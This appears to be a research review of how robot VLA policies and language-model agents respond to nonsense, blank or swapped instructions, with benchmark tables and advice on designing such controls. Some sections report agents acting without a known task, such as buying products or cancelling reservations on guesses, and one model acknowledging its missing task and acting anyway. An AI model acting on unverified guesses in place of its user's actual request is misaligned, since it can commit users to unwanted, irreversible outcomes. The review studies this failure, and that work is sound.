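The researchers trained π0.5 on a real arm with 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle of three identical cups and one demonstration for each of the other two. When asked for the left or right cup, the model reached for the middle one in 15 of 20 trials without guidance and 12 of 20 with it. When the objects were three drinks, with the same imbalance in demonstrations, it reached for the requested can in 19 of 20 trials without guidance. A dominant training task doesn't always override the instruction, and visible differences between the objects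 may help the model follow it.

A few extra demonstrations helped more than guidance did. Across four less-practised tasks, 3 of 40 trials without guidance succeeded with no demonstrations of those tasks, 8 with one demonstration of each, and 22 with two. With guidance, 8, 20 and 30 trials succeeded.

In RoboFollow, guidance cut π0.5's completion rate on one family of trained tasks from 89.4% to 46.9% at ω = 1.2 and to 25.0% at ω = 1.5. Guo and colleagues explain that when a scene allows many tasks, the movement predicted without text could belong to any of them, so the difference that guidance amplifies is mostly noise. In LIBERO, by contrast, the image alone usually produces a stable prediction of the movement for the scene's one familiar task. The method may therefore work best where the training data have made the instruction redundant.

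### Training on more tasks per scene

Hou and Zhao tried to fix the data. They first wrote 59 new tasks for existing LIBERO starting states and tested π0.5 on each for 20 episodes. It succeeded in 93.8% of episodes on the 40 original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. When the new task changed the object, it succeeded in 29.3% of episodes, but when the task changed the destination, it failed in all 260.

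They conclude that π0.5 almost completely ignores destinations. But they recorded only success, so the zero success rate could include attempts in which the robot headed for the right place and failed. In Xie and Alanwar's swaps in LIBERO Goal, π0.5 did nearly all the requested tasks, including tasks that differ only in where the bowl should go. It can use a destination in a familiar sentence, so the problem may lie in unfamiliar combinations.

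Hou and Zhao then trained π0.5 on demonstrations of some of the new tasks.

| Training tasks | New tasks tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | The same 1 | 3.75% | 90% |
| 1 original, 5 new | The 5 new | 0% | 28% |
| 40 original, 5 new | The 5 new | 0% | 4% |
| 16 new | The same 16 | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 40 original, 16 new | The 16 new | 26.2% | 27.5% |

The abstract describes the first result as a rise from 0% to 90%, although the detailed results give 3.75% as the starting point. The 90% is nine successes in ten episodes. It isn't evidence of instruction following, because a policy trained on a single task can succeed without reading the instruction, and Hou and Zhao themselves attribute the result to memorisation. A better check would have been to put the policy back in the same scene with the original instruction and see whether its behaviour changed.

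The gains shrank as the number of tasks grew. Adding the 40 original tasks to training on the five new ones cut success on the new ones from 28% to 4%, which Hou and Zhao call dilution. Training on 16 new tasks alone made the policy worse at them than before, perhaps because it lost skills it had learned on the original tasks that partly carried over to the new ones. Trained on all 56 tasks, it did about as well on the new tasks as it had before this training, while its success on the original tasks fell from 93.8% to 85.5%.

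The experiment is too small to show that this pattern reflects a fundamental limitation of current VLA models, as they believe. They trained only a small set of added weights on one graphics card, with at most about 4,100 demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues also trained only added weights, but they used more varied scenes, and their π0.5 still followed most swaps.

Newer models may do better too. *π0.7* (2026) tests Physical Intelligence's later π model on requests that contradict habits it learned in training, such as putting rubbish in the bin for dishes and dishes in the rubbish. The paper reports a significant improvement in instruction following over π0.5 and π0.6.

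### Swapping the fruit

In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested a π0.5 policy trained on ten simulated tasks, including one in which the robot puts a named fruit on a plate. In one test, they left the scene alone and changed the fruit named in the instruction, for example from "pear" to "peach" when both were on the table. The robot reached for the original fruit in all ten episodes. With so few episodes, the true rate could be as low as about 70%, but the policy clearly wasn't following the new name reliably.

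They then kept the instruction and swapped the target with another object. The robot grasped the target in its new place in only 3 of 18 episodes and otherwise reached for the old location, so it is unlikely that it was looking for a particular fruit. Changing the fruit's name in the first test had no effect, so the name was probably not directing the arm to a remembered spot either. Together, the tests suggest that the robot had memorised where to reach based on the rest of the scene.

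A gibberish test would have left open whether the robot could respond to a proper request for the peach.

### Separating the choice from the execution

To tell wrong choices from failed execution, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, check whether a failed episode completed one of the other tasks available in the scene. If S is the rate of correct completions and D the rate of completing another task, their language following rate is

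L = S / (S + D).

On familiar single-arm tasks, π0.5 had a success rate of 62.8% and a language following rate of 87.6%. The language following rate leaves out episodes in which the robot completes no task, even if it was plainly heading for the wrong object. Together, the two rates imply that π0.5 completed a wrong task in about 9% of episodes and no task in about 28%. With unfamiliar kinds of objects, its success rate was 26.4% and its language following rate was 44.1%, so it completed a wrong task more often than the right one.

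An average over instructions can also overstate how well a policy with a fixed preference follows instructions. If a robot always takes the red block, it will be right half the time when the instructions alternate between red and blue. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by replaying each starting state once for every possible target. It counts a state as a success only if the policy chooses correctly every time, so the robot that always takes the red block scores zero.

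Ten policies passed this test on 3.9% of 1,000 starting states. Choosing without regard to the instruction would have passed on 16%, so the policies did worse than chance, as one would expect if they had fixed preferences. An agent that used OpenAI's GPT-6 to control the robot through software tools passed on 88%, so the instructions were clear and feasible. The policies had trained on tasks in which they never needed the instruction to tell objects apart. Two of them still followed instructions about colour, which is further evidence that redundant training data don't affect every model in the same way.

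### What swaps and nonsense prompts each reveal

Swapping in another valid instruction gives the policy a correct task to perform, so unlike a nonsense prompt, it can show that the policy follows instructions. In Fang and colleagues' tests, π0 appeared much more dependent on language than π0.5 judging by blank instructions alone, but the two touched the requested object about equally often after a swap. Swaps also have limits. The SmolVLA models passed them in LIBERO Goal but couldn't handle a few harmless extra words.

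Nonsense prompts help explain why a model fails when its instruction is swapped for one that names a different task. OpenVLA-OFT mostly did the scene's usual task whether the instruction was blank or named a different task, so the text had little effect on its behavior in those scenes. π0 did the usual task more often when the instruction named a different one than when there was no text. The wording therefore affected π0, but it often still did the usual task when given a valid new instruction.

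Nonsense prompts also show what a policy does without a meaningful instruction. π0.5, for example, still reached for something in every InstructMove scene, which its good results on swaps would have hidden.

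## Language-model agents whose task is replaced with "xxxx"

Most of the robots discussed so far could only move. Given gibberish, they could do the scene's usual task, do something else or fail, and the person couldn't tell from any of these that the instruction made no sense. An agent built on a language model can also reply, so asking what the task is would be an obviously acceptable response to a nonsense prompt. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how often such agents ask by replacing the task with "xxxx" partway through a job. The agents usually carried on.

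### Three text environments

ALFWorld is a text version of household chores like those in ALFRED. The agent reads short descriptions of a home and gives commands such as "take cellphone 1 from desk 1". In ScienceWorld, the agent does simulated school science tasks, such as heating a substance, wiring a circuit or timing an object on an inclined plane. It often reports the result by putting something in the right box. WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent looks for a product that meets a request, chooses options such as colour and size, and buys it.

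Liu and colleagues took 400 states from the middle of recorded runs, 150 each from ALFWorld and ScienceWorld and 100 from WebShop. They replaced every copy of the task with "xxxx" but kept the earlier actions, the environment's replies, the current observation and the available commands. They removed the agent's earlier reasoning and excluded WebShop runs with visible search terms, because both could have repeated the task.

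The prompt called for some analysis, followed by either an action or a question for the user. Each model responded ten times to each state. The table gives the share of responses in which the model acted and, in brackets, the share in which it asked about the task. The GPT-5.6-Sol version dates from July 2026.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3% (18.7%) | 36.7% (63.3%) | 94.6% (5.4%) |
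| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% (22.5%) | 41.9% (56.7%) | 96.0% (3.0%) |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% (10.7%) | 92.3% (6.1%) | 92.6% (0.4%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% (8.1%) | 91.8% (6.1%) | 99.2% (0.0%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% (1.1%) | 91.6% (3.5%) | 92.1% (0.0%) |

The prompt allowed models to ask a question but didn't recommend it, so the researchers overstate its effect when they write that models act "even when prompted to ask for clarification". The environments' usual instructions also stayed in place, including a step count and, in WebShop, guidelines on when to stop browsing and make progress. These may have encouraged the models to act. Still, every model could easily ask but mostly didn't, except for GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in ScienceWorld.

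### States that suggest a next step

The researchers then sorted the states by whether the visible history suggested a particular next action. If the agent has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe, the obvious next step is to open the safe. If it has picked up the phone but hasn't gone anywhere yet, it still has to choose a destination. In WebShop, a page with every option selected suggests buying, but if an option is unselected, the agent still has a choice to make.

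The table shows how often each model acted when the history suggested a next step and when it left a choice open.

| Model | ALFWorld, next step / open choice | ScienceWorld, next step / open choice | WebShop, next step / open choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.7% / 28.9% | 60.2% / 1.8% | 100% / 89.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93.7% / 14.3% | 58.4% / 13.9% | 99.8% / 92.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.3% / 58.3% | 95.8% / 87.5% | 98.0% / 87.2% |
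| Qwen3-32B | 96.3% / 76.9% | 97.2% / 87.5% | 99.2% / 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.5% / 95.4% | 95.8% / 92.1% | 96.4% / 87.8% |

In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol requested the task in 71.1% of responses when it had to choose what to do itself, but almost never when the next step looked obvious. It could evidently detect that the task was missing. The smaller Qwen models acted at nearly the same rate in both kinds of state, so this pattern is much stronger in some models than in others.

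The overall action rates therefore depend heavily on which states the researchers sampled. In ALFWorld, 104 states suggested a next step, 35 left a choice open, and 11 were unclear. If the sample had contained equal numbers of the first two kinds, GPT-5.6-Sol would have acted in about 64% of responses instead of 81.3%.

The comparison is also observational, since the two groups of states can differ in other ways, such as how far the job has progressed. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the researchers developed the grouping as they went and adjusted it by hand, though without using the models' responses. In WebShop, they fixed the groups before collecting responses, and GPT-5.6-Sol showed a much smaller difference there.

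### Whether continuing is a reasonable guess

One could object that these agents still had good evidence about the task. The recorded actions came from runs with a real task, so an agent holding a phone beside a safe can reasonably infer that it should put the phone in the safe. Fang and colleagues' product formula supports the same argument for robots, and the history here gives more specific evidence of the task than a single image would.

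Some models reasoned this way explicitly. Qwen3.5-Plus, on a page selling curtains, noted that it had no stated goal but had just selected grey. It assumed grey was required ("otherwise why click it?") and bought the curtains. This inference is sensible, but the model could not check the size, the price limit or anything else the user might have asked for.

The consequences of a wrong guess also vary, since opening a safe commits the user to very little, whereas a purchase may be hard to reverse. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge whether each action depended on the missing details or would have suited several plausible goals. In responses that openly acknowledged the missing task, 99–100% of actions in WebShop depended on the missing details for the four models other than GPT-5.6-Sol, compared with 38–90% in the other two environments. GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged the problem too rarely for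 its percentages to mean much.

In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged the missing task in 2.7% of the responses where it acted, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so in 91.9%. This difference doesn't show that GPT-5.6-Sol was less aware of the problem, because it returned a median of 106 characters of analysis, compared with 3,056 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and so had much less text in which an acknowledgement could appear. The DeepSeek result does show that a model can write that it lacks the task and then act anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found a similar gap in question answering, where models often recognised an ambiguous question when asked to judge it but otherwise mostly answered it directly.

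To measure how much guessing hurts performance, Liu and colleagues ran 6,750 complete episodes from the beginning of a task, using damaged descriptions instead of "xxxx". In ALFWorld, "put a kettle in the shelf" might become "kettle shelf". In ScienceWorld, a rule about which of two boxes to use might omit the boxes' colours. In WebShop, the request might name two conflicting sizes. If an agent asked about the missing requirement, it received the full original task. In a third condition, the researchers blocked questions.

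The table gives GPT-5.6-Sol's success rates over 150 episodes in each condition. The last column covers the condition in which it could ask.

| Environment | Full task | Damaged task, could ask | Damaged task, could not ask | Asked at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 94.7% | 90.0% | 94.0% | 0% |
| ScienceWorld | 84.0% | 52.0% | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| WebShop | 36.0% | 31.3% | 31.3% | 0% |

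The objection is well supported in ALFWorld. "Kettle shelf" still contains the information the agent needs, and GPT-5.6-Sol did about as well with it as with the full sentence, so asking the user a question would have wasted their time.

ScienceWorld is different because the agent can't learn from the environment which box the user wants. GPT-5.6-Sol failed 62 damaged tasks that it had completed with the full description, and it asked no questions in 59 of those episodes. Its success rate was 17 points higher when it could ask than when it couldn't, so its few questions probably helped. Across all five models, agents asked no questions in 82.2% of the episodes in which they could ask.

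These episodes show that an agent's guess can be good in one environment and poor in another, and that GPT-5.6-Sol only partly adjusted how often it asked. They can't settle whether carrying on under "xxxx" was reasonable, because their descriptions were damaged from the start, while "xxxx" removed the description halfway through the task. To find out, the researchers would have to let the agents finish the interrupted jobs and check how often they met the original request.

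### Asking and acting in newer tests

Several groups tested other models in the second half of 2026, mostly by removing part of a task. None repeated the "xxxx" design, but their tests help distinguish one model's behaviour from that of language agents in general.

The closest test is in *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which includes requests with no stated goal. A request might name a file without saying what to do with it. GPT-5.6-Sol asked for clarification in 31.9–38.2% of these runs, depending on the harness, the software that supplies the model with context and tools. The harness mattered far more for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which asked in 12.5% of runs with one harness and 61.8% with another. The rate of asking therefore depends on the harness and prompt as well as the model.

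Huang and colleagues also show why an unfinished task is poor evidence that an agent held back. In one harness, GLM-5.3 had 112 runs with a missing goal in which it neither finished the task nor broke any rule. It asked a question in 55 of them and simply did not finish in the other 57.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some of their requirements unsaid. On information tasks, two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, asked a question in 23.0% and 11.8% of cases, while no other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions from all the models, only 24% concerned something the user had left out, and 53% concerned something the user had already stated.

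The same two models were much more careful when they could see a sign of a problem. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to carry out irreversible actions such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two records matched the description. When the search returned one reservation but reported that there were two, 36 earlier models went ahead in 54% of runs on average. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra opened the other record and never cancelled anything. When the search gave no hint of a second reservation, these three models acted in 93–100% of runs.

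The agent was hardly at fault for acting in that last case, since it had no way to know about the second record. The contrast suggests that the newest models might also ask more often than GPT-5.6-Sol when the task reads "xxxx", because the string is a visible sign that something is wrong. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because these users did state a task.

Older models varied just as widely. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 of 100 sessions with incomplete office tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

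An agent that answered every request with a question would get a perfect score on the "xxxx" test but be useless. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by pairing each task that an agent should refuse or query with a nearly identical one that it should complete. An agent gets credit only for handling both correctly, so one that always acts or never acts scores zero. Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. The timing of the question also matters, because some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

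Scoring only the final result can hide guesswork. *EA-Bench* (Xu, Wan and Zhao, 2026) gave nine models office tasks with missing, conflicting or distracting information, and checked whether each agent had obtained the facts it needed. In the easier group, 22.7% of the successful results under these conditions were not fully supported by information the agent had gathered. An agent might guess a value that only the user knew, or skip a relevant file, and happen to be right.

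### How fine-tuning changes the use of the task

Liu and colleagues suggest that training may teach agents to continue without checking the task, because the history makes the recorded action predictable. Lian and colleagues give much the same explanation for robots, except that the image makes the action predictable.

To look for this effect, they fine-tuned seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (3 billion for the smallest Llama model) on runs with complete task descriptions. At several points in training, they measured how much attention the words of a fixed response paid to the words of the task,

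T = average of α(q, k) over response words q and task words k,

where α(q, k) is the weight that position q gives to position k, averaged over the model's layers and attention heads. Overall, attention to the task fell during training and attention to the current observation rose, even though every prompt still contained the full task.

Attention can't show reduced reliance on the task, although the researchers write that it "directly shows" this. Like Jiang and colleagues' measure for robots, attention misses information that reaches the response indirectly. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and therefore also tested behaviour.

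The behavioural test was a valid swap. It used 458 cases chosen because the recorded action no longer suited the new request. For example, the recorded action might be to choose blue when the new task asked for red. The test measured how often the model still took the old action. The table gives this rate before fine-tuning and after 800 training steps for five of the seven models.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
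|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.4% → 21.1% | 0.5% → 10.2% | 10.0% → 8.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% → 14.3% | 0.6% → 6.6% | 7.4% → 12.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% → 18.9% | 1.0% → 9.1% | 6.3% → 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% → 42.9% | 0.0% → 16.3% | 0.1% → 19.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 6.0% → 55.0% | 2.2% → 33.1% | 4.9% → 22.9% |

The rate rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. By the end, Ministral-8B failed to follow a clear instruction in more than half of its ALFWorld responses, repeating the unsuitable action.

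It is less certain that the models had become less sensitive to the task. Before fine-tuning, a model may rarely produce the recorded action under any task, because it hasn't learned how people or agents usually proceed in that environment. Responses without a readable action also count as not repeating the recorded one. Suppose that before fine-tuning, a model chose the recorded action 5% of the time under the original task and 1% under the new one, and that these rates rose to 70% and 14% afterwards. Under the new task, the unsuitable action would have become 14 times as common, but it would still be five times as likely under the original task. Reporting the rates under both tasks would show how much of the increase comes from learning the environment.

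The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on demonstrations that restated the task before every action, but the old actions still became more frequent during training. In one case, the model correctly wrote that it had to put two cellphones in the safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding rather than for imitating successful runs, also increased the rate of old actions in Qwen3-4B, from 10.0% to 34.8% in WebShop and from 1.4% to 12.6% in ALFWorld.

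### A loss that compares two tasks

Liu and colleagues propose an extra term in training called Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood (TPNLL). The negative log-likelihood L of a response is low when the model finds the response probable and high when it finds it surprising. A model that uses the task should find a recorded response more surprising if someone replaces the task with a different one. They measure this with the ratio

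ρ = L(response | other task) / L(response | own task),

leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The training loss is then

loss = ordinary loss + λ · average of max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ),

where ρ₀ is the same ratio before fine-tuning and λ is 0.3. The extra term is zero as long as the ratio stays at or above its starting value.

For example, suppose a response starts with a loss of 1.0 under its own task and 1.5 under another, so ρ₀ = 1.5. Training lowers these losses to 0.20 and 0.22. The model now predicts the response nearly as well under the wrong task as under the right one, and ρ is only 1.1. The logarithms of the two ratios differ by 0.31, which adds a penalty of about 0.09 to the loss. If the loss under the other task had fallen only to 0.30, the ratio would still be 1.5 and there would be no penalty. LangForce uses a related comparison for robots between predictions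 with and without the instruction.

The researchers tested the method on kinds of tasks or products that were absent from training. These are the average success rates over three training runs:

| Model and environment | Ordinary fine-tuning | With TPNLL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | 54.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, ScienceWorld | 25.4% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, WebShop | 47.3% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, average | 47.1% | 52.6% |
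| Llama-3.1-8B, average | 36.8% | 40.1% |

The ALFWorld gain for Qwen3-8B could be due to chance, since there were only three runs each and its results varied by several points between runs. The ScienceWorld gain is much clearer, and the averages rose for all three models. TPNLL also made agents repeat old actions less after their task was replaced. A version for reinforcement learning lowered Qwen3-4B's final rate from 34.8% to 28.4% in WebShop and from 12.6% to 8.6% in ALFWorld, so most of the problem remained.

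TPNLL normally picks another task with similar wording. When the other task was chosen at random, success stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because a response about cellphones is already unlikely given an unrelated task, so the comparison adds little to training.

The loss is also meant to improve the model's actions, but it covers the whole response, including the reasoning. A model could keep the ratio high by assigning the reasoning a low probability under the wrong task while still choosing the same action, like the model that restated its task correctly and then used the drawer. The lower repetition rates suggest that TPNLL affects the actions to some extent. But every training example has a proper task and a recorded action, so the training doesn't teach a model to ask for clarification when the task is "xxxx".

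### Teaching a robot to reject impossible requests

A robot policy can learn to reply if its training includes replies. In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a version of LLARVA, an earlier VLA model, to respond in words when a request rests on a false premise. They call the method Instruct-Verify-and-Act (IVA). If the task is to close a jar and the person asks the robot to close a blue safe, it should reply that it sees no safe and ask whether the person means the jar. If asked to "open the top elephant", it should explain that there is no elephant and stop.

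The training data covered nine simulated tasks, with 800 episodes each. About 20% of episodes contained an absurd request like the elephant. Another 65% contained plausible but mistaken requests, inserted at a tenth of their steps.

IVA caught every plausible mistake in the test. It caught all the absurd requests on seven tasks and 80% on the other two, an average of 95.6%. The researchers report 97.8% for absurd requests, but that is the average over both kinds. Ordinary LLARVA caught none, as expected, since it never learned to reject requests. With valid instructions, IVA succeeded in 42.7% of episodes and LLARVA in 38.7%, so learning to reject requests didn't noticeably harm IVA's ordinary performance.

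These detection rates don't show how well IVA checks a request against what it sees, because each test scene belonged to a familiar task. A policy that objected whenever the sentence named anything other than the task's usual object would do just as well, but it would also wrongly reject requests for other objects that were present. Testing such valid requests alongside the false ones would reveal this. The combined score also gives a lot of credit to a robot that can object but not act. On the jar task, IVA scored 50% overall by rejecting every false request, even though it never closed the jar.

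Without such training, a VLA model cannot refuse in words, so researchers have to judge from its movements whether it gave up. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) gave eight VLA models LIBERO instructions that contradicted themselves, named absent objects, misdescribed the scene or asked for something physically impossible. π0.5 still completed the original task in 77.2% of episodes, compared with 94.5% when the instruction was valid. OpenVLA completed it in only 22.5%, down from 78.7%, which might look like a refusal to act.

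In some episodes, a model failed with the false premise but had succeeded from the same starting state with a valid instruction. In these failures, OpenVLA's hand still made, on average, 69% of its usual approach towards the original object, and the averages for the other models were between 59% and 74%. Many of the robots had apparently started the original task and then failed to complete it.

Telling the models to check the premises first didn't reliably help. For π0-FAST, this extra text lowered completion of the original task under false premises by 20.8 points, but it disrupted valid tasks more, lowering success with valid instructions by 38.8 points.

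## How to design and report the control

A success rate under a nonsense prompt is hard to interpret on its own. The table compares some of the cases above. Most of the conclusions in its last column needed a second test, usually a valid swap.

| Agent and setting | Replacement text | What the agent could infer without it | Outcome | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 on a humanoid, breaking ice | One remark about the weather | The task | 84% success, 77% with the instruction | It didn't need the instruction, but nobody asked it for a different task |
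| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO Object | Gibberish or blank | The task | 97–100% | It ignored text here, including valid swaps |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO Goal | Gibberish or blank | Only that it was one of ten tasks | 10–13% | It used text, since it obeyed 97% of valid swaps |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO Object | Random sentences | The task | 52.8%, 98.5% with the instruction | Strange text disrupted it, but valid swaps hardly ever redirected it |
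| SmolVLA, LIBERO Goal | Blank | Only that it was one of ten tasks | 0% | It obeyed valid swaps, but two extra adverbs also made it fail |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, WebShop | "xxxx" partway through | Often the next step | Acted in 94.6% of responses | It rarely asked, though some of its guesses may have been good |

### One policy, seven research groups

Researchers have repeated the control most often with π0.5 on LIBERO Goal. Six groups gave the model text that identified no task. A seventh group gave it the correct instruction in nine languages other than English (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2026, *When Does Language Matter?*).

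| Group | Text | Success with this text | Success with the proper instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Random sentences | 11.7% | 98.0% |
| Xie and Alanwar (swapped episodes) | Gibberish or blank | 7–12% | 97% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Blank | 11.4% | 97.2% |
| Zhan and colleagues | "Do something" | 10.8% | 97.2% |
| Jang, Choi and colleagues | Blank | 9.0% | 96.0% |
| Grant and colleagues | Function words | 8.0% | 92.7% |
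| Ide and colleagues | Blank | 4.8% | 87.4% |
| Dong and colleagues | Correct instruction, translated | 11.4–16.8% | 97.6% |

This looks like a solid replication, but arithmetic accounts for much of the agreement. Let qⱼ be the probability that the robot completes task j when it can't identify the request. All ten tasks share one scene, so qⱼ doesn't depend on which task the experimenters had in mind. If they test K tasks equally often, average success on the original task is

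(q₁ + q₂ + … + q_K) / K.

If the robot completes at most one task per episode, the sum in brackets is the share of episodes in which it completes any task. For a policy that always turns on the stove, that share is 1, which gives an average success rate of 10% in Goal. No policy can average more than 10% there without identifying the request.

The formula fits the data of Jang, Choi and colleagues well. Their robot completed some task in 94.0% of blank episodes, so the formula predicts 9.4% success on the original task, and they observed 9.0%. Ide and colleagues found 4.8%, which by the same formula implies that their robot completed a task in only about half of its blank episodes. Their version of π0.5 carried out fifty planned actions before looking at the scene again. On LIBERO Object, reducing this to ten raised its success with proper instructions from 85.7% to 98.2%, so clumsier execution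 may explain part of the low 4.8%.

In the Object suite, where this ceiling doesn't apply, the groups' results differ much more. With a blank instruction, π0.5 did the usual task in 31.6% of episodes in Grant and colleagues' tests and 51.8% in Zhan and colleagues'. With unreadable text, it did so in 62–72% of episodes in Xie and Alanwar's tests. A score near 10% in Goal shows that the policy couldn't identify the task, but little else about its behaviour.

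What counts as nonsense depends on the policy. π0.5 scored 11.4% on instructions correctly translated into Korean, about the same as on a random sentence. Poor translation probably wasn't the cause, because when Dong and colleagues translated the instructions back into English, the models' predictions matched those for the original wording 98–99% of the time. On Chinese instructions, π0.5 scored 16.8%, which is above the ceiling, so it may have understood a little Chinese.

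### Choosing the scenes

The control needs at least one scene in which the robot can do several tasks, and experimenters should first confirm that it does each one when given the correct instruction. Otherwise, failure under a nonsense prompt may only reflect a lack of skill. A second scene that makes the task obvious is also useful, because it shows how strange text affects a policy that could infer the task without instructions.

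A benchmark can have many starting states that barely differ. Ide and colleagues found that in six of the ten LIBERO Object tasks, the target is in exactly the same place in all 50 starting states. In the other four, it moves by at most 1.9 cm. When they moved the targets by 4 to 12 cm and gave the proper instructions, X-VLA's success rate fell from 97.8% to 22.1%, while π0.5's fell only from 98.2% to 89.5%. So a policy that often succeeds under gibberish from the standard starting states could be repeating a memorised movement that would miss if the target were moved a few centimetres.

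Moving objects can also make a task impossible, so the researchers kept only the placements where a separate model succeeded at least 75% of the time. Experimenters could choose scenes for a nonsense-prompt control in the same way.

### Conditions to run together

No single replacement text separates all the possible causes of a change in behaviour. The examples below are for the instruction "put the bowl on the stove". Every condition should use the same starting states, time limit and other settings.

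| Condition | Example | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, run twice | "put the bowl on the stove" | The effect of the text from ordinary variation between runs |
| Paraphrase | "set the bowl down on top of the stove" | A change of wording from a change of request |
| Neutral suffix | "put the bowl on the stove presumably meanwhile" | Unfamiliar text from missing information |
| Several unrelated sentences, matched in length | "the library opens late on Sundays" | The effect of nonsense in general from the quirks or length of one sentence |
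| Gibberish | "gix vhe nolw ob fre zoxte" | The effect of familiar words from the effect of having any text |
| Blank | An empty string | The effect of a particular string from the lack of an instruction |
| Valid swap | "turn on the stove" | Following a new request from merely reacting to new text |

Repeating the original instruction shows how much success rates can differ by chance. In one part of their study, Ide and colleagues happened to run the same instructions twice, and the success rates differed by at most 1.0 point for every model and suite. In a setup that stable, a five-point drop with nonsense prompts would probably be a real effect.

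The drop in success under a paraphrased instruction helps interpret the drop under an unrelated sentence. *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa* reports that human paraphrases lowered success by nearly 20%. If an unrelated sentence lowers it by a similar amount, the policy may be reacting to unfamiliar wording in both cases.

In MESA, Wilcox and colleagues replaced the prompt with an instruction drawn at random from the whole benchmark. π0.5's success dropped substantially, and it succeeded only when it happened to attempt the right task. If the policy was trained on these instructions, unfamiliar wording can't explain such a drop. But a randomly drawn instruction may be the correct one by chance, or it may describe a different task that is either possible or impossible in the scene. Experimenters should sort the draws into these three groups and score the different but possible tasks as valid swaps.

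### Choosing and checking the text

An unrelated sentence shouldn't mention anything the robot could see or do in the scene. For their random suffixes, Ide and colleagues made a list of 200 words about places, nature, culture and time. They left out every word in the benchmark's instructions, along with words for manner, speed, size and direction. Someone should also read the finished sentences, because a word filter misses synonyms and commands. About four in ten of the random sentences that Jiang and colleagues generated were commands.

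Experimenters should search the training data too. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (2026) finds that many robot datasets use highly repetitive, template-like commands. Almost any ordinary sentence will be unfamiliar to a policy trained on these datasets, but a sentence that follows the same template may accidentally work as a request.

Running more episodes can't make up for using too few sentences. Suppose that a policy's true success rate varies from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation s. With m sentences and n episodes in total, the standard error of the average success rate p is roughly

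√[ s²/m + p(1 − p)/n ].

If s is 10 points, the standard error with five sentences is at least 4.5 points, however many episodes the experimenters run. With twenty sentences, the minimum is 2.2 points.

Sentences with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens. Ide and colleagues matched their filler text to LIBERO-Plus's stray settings by word count, but the filler had fewer tokens for 8,493 of 10,002 distinct instructions. The filler still caused most of the loss that the stray settings caused, so the mismatch mattered little there. A mismatch could matter more for models that cut off long inputs, because text placed before a request could push part of the request past the cutoff.

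Tokenization might also explain an odd result for OpenVLA-OFT. Gibberish barely affects the model on LIBERO Object, yet Dong and colleagues found that it succeeded in 97.8% of episodes with Spanish instructions but 73.2% with Arabic ones. Tokenizers often split Arabic into many more pieces than Spanish, so the Arabic instructions may have been unusually long for the model. Experimenters can rule out such effects by matching the strings' token counts under the policy's own tokenizer, as Grant and colleagues did with their function words.

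A blank instruction needs a separate check because some policies, such as STEVE-1, were trained to act without an instruction. Experimenters should look for empty instructions in the training data and for code that removes instructions during training. They should also record what the model receives at test time, since the software may insert the instruction into a template that still contains words when the instruction is blank. If the policy was trained on blank instructions, its blank result reflects a learned response, and averaging it with the gibberish results would be misleading.

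### When to change the text

Most of the robot experiments change the instruction for the whole episode, although a policy may need it only at certain moments. Dong and colleagues measured this with the ratio

rₜ = gₜ(text) / [ gₜ(image) + ε ].

Here gₜ is the average size of a gradient, which measures how much the action at step t would change if the model's encoding of a word or image patch changed slightly. The constant ε prevents division by zero. A high ratio means the action is relatively sensitive to the words at that step.

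The ratio varied over an episode and tended to be higher at the steps where a translated instruction moved the model's internal values furthest from those under the English one. The researchers then tried correcting the translated runs by shifting these values towards ones recorded with English instructions. The table gives π0.5's average success over the four LIBERO suites, as a range over the nine languages.

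| Steps corrected | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 55–61% |
| Randomly chosen steps | 64–68% |
| The same number of language-sensitive steps | 80–82% |
| All steps | 79–82% |

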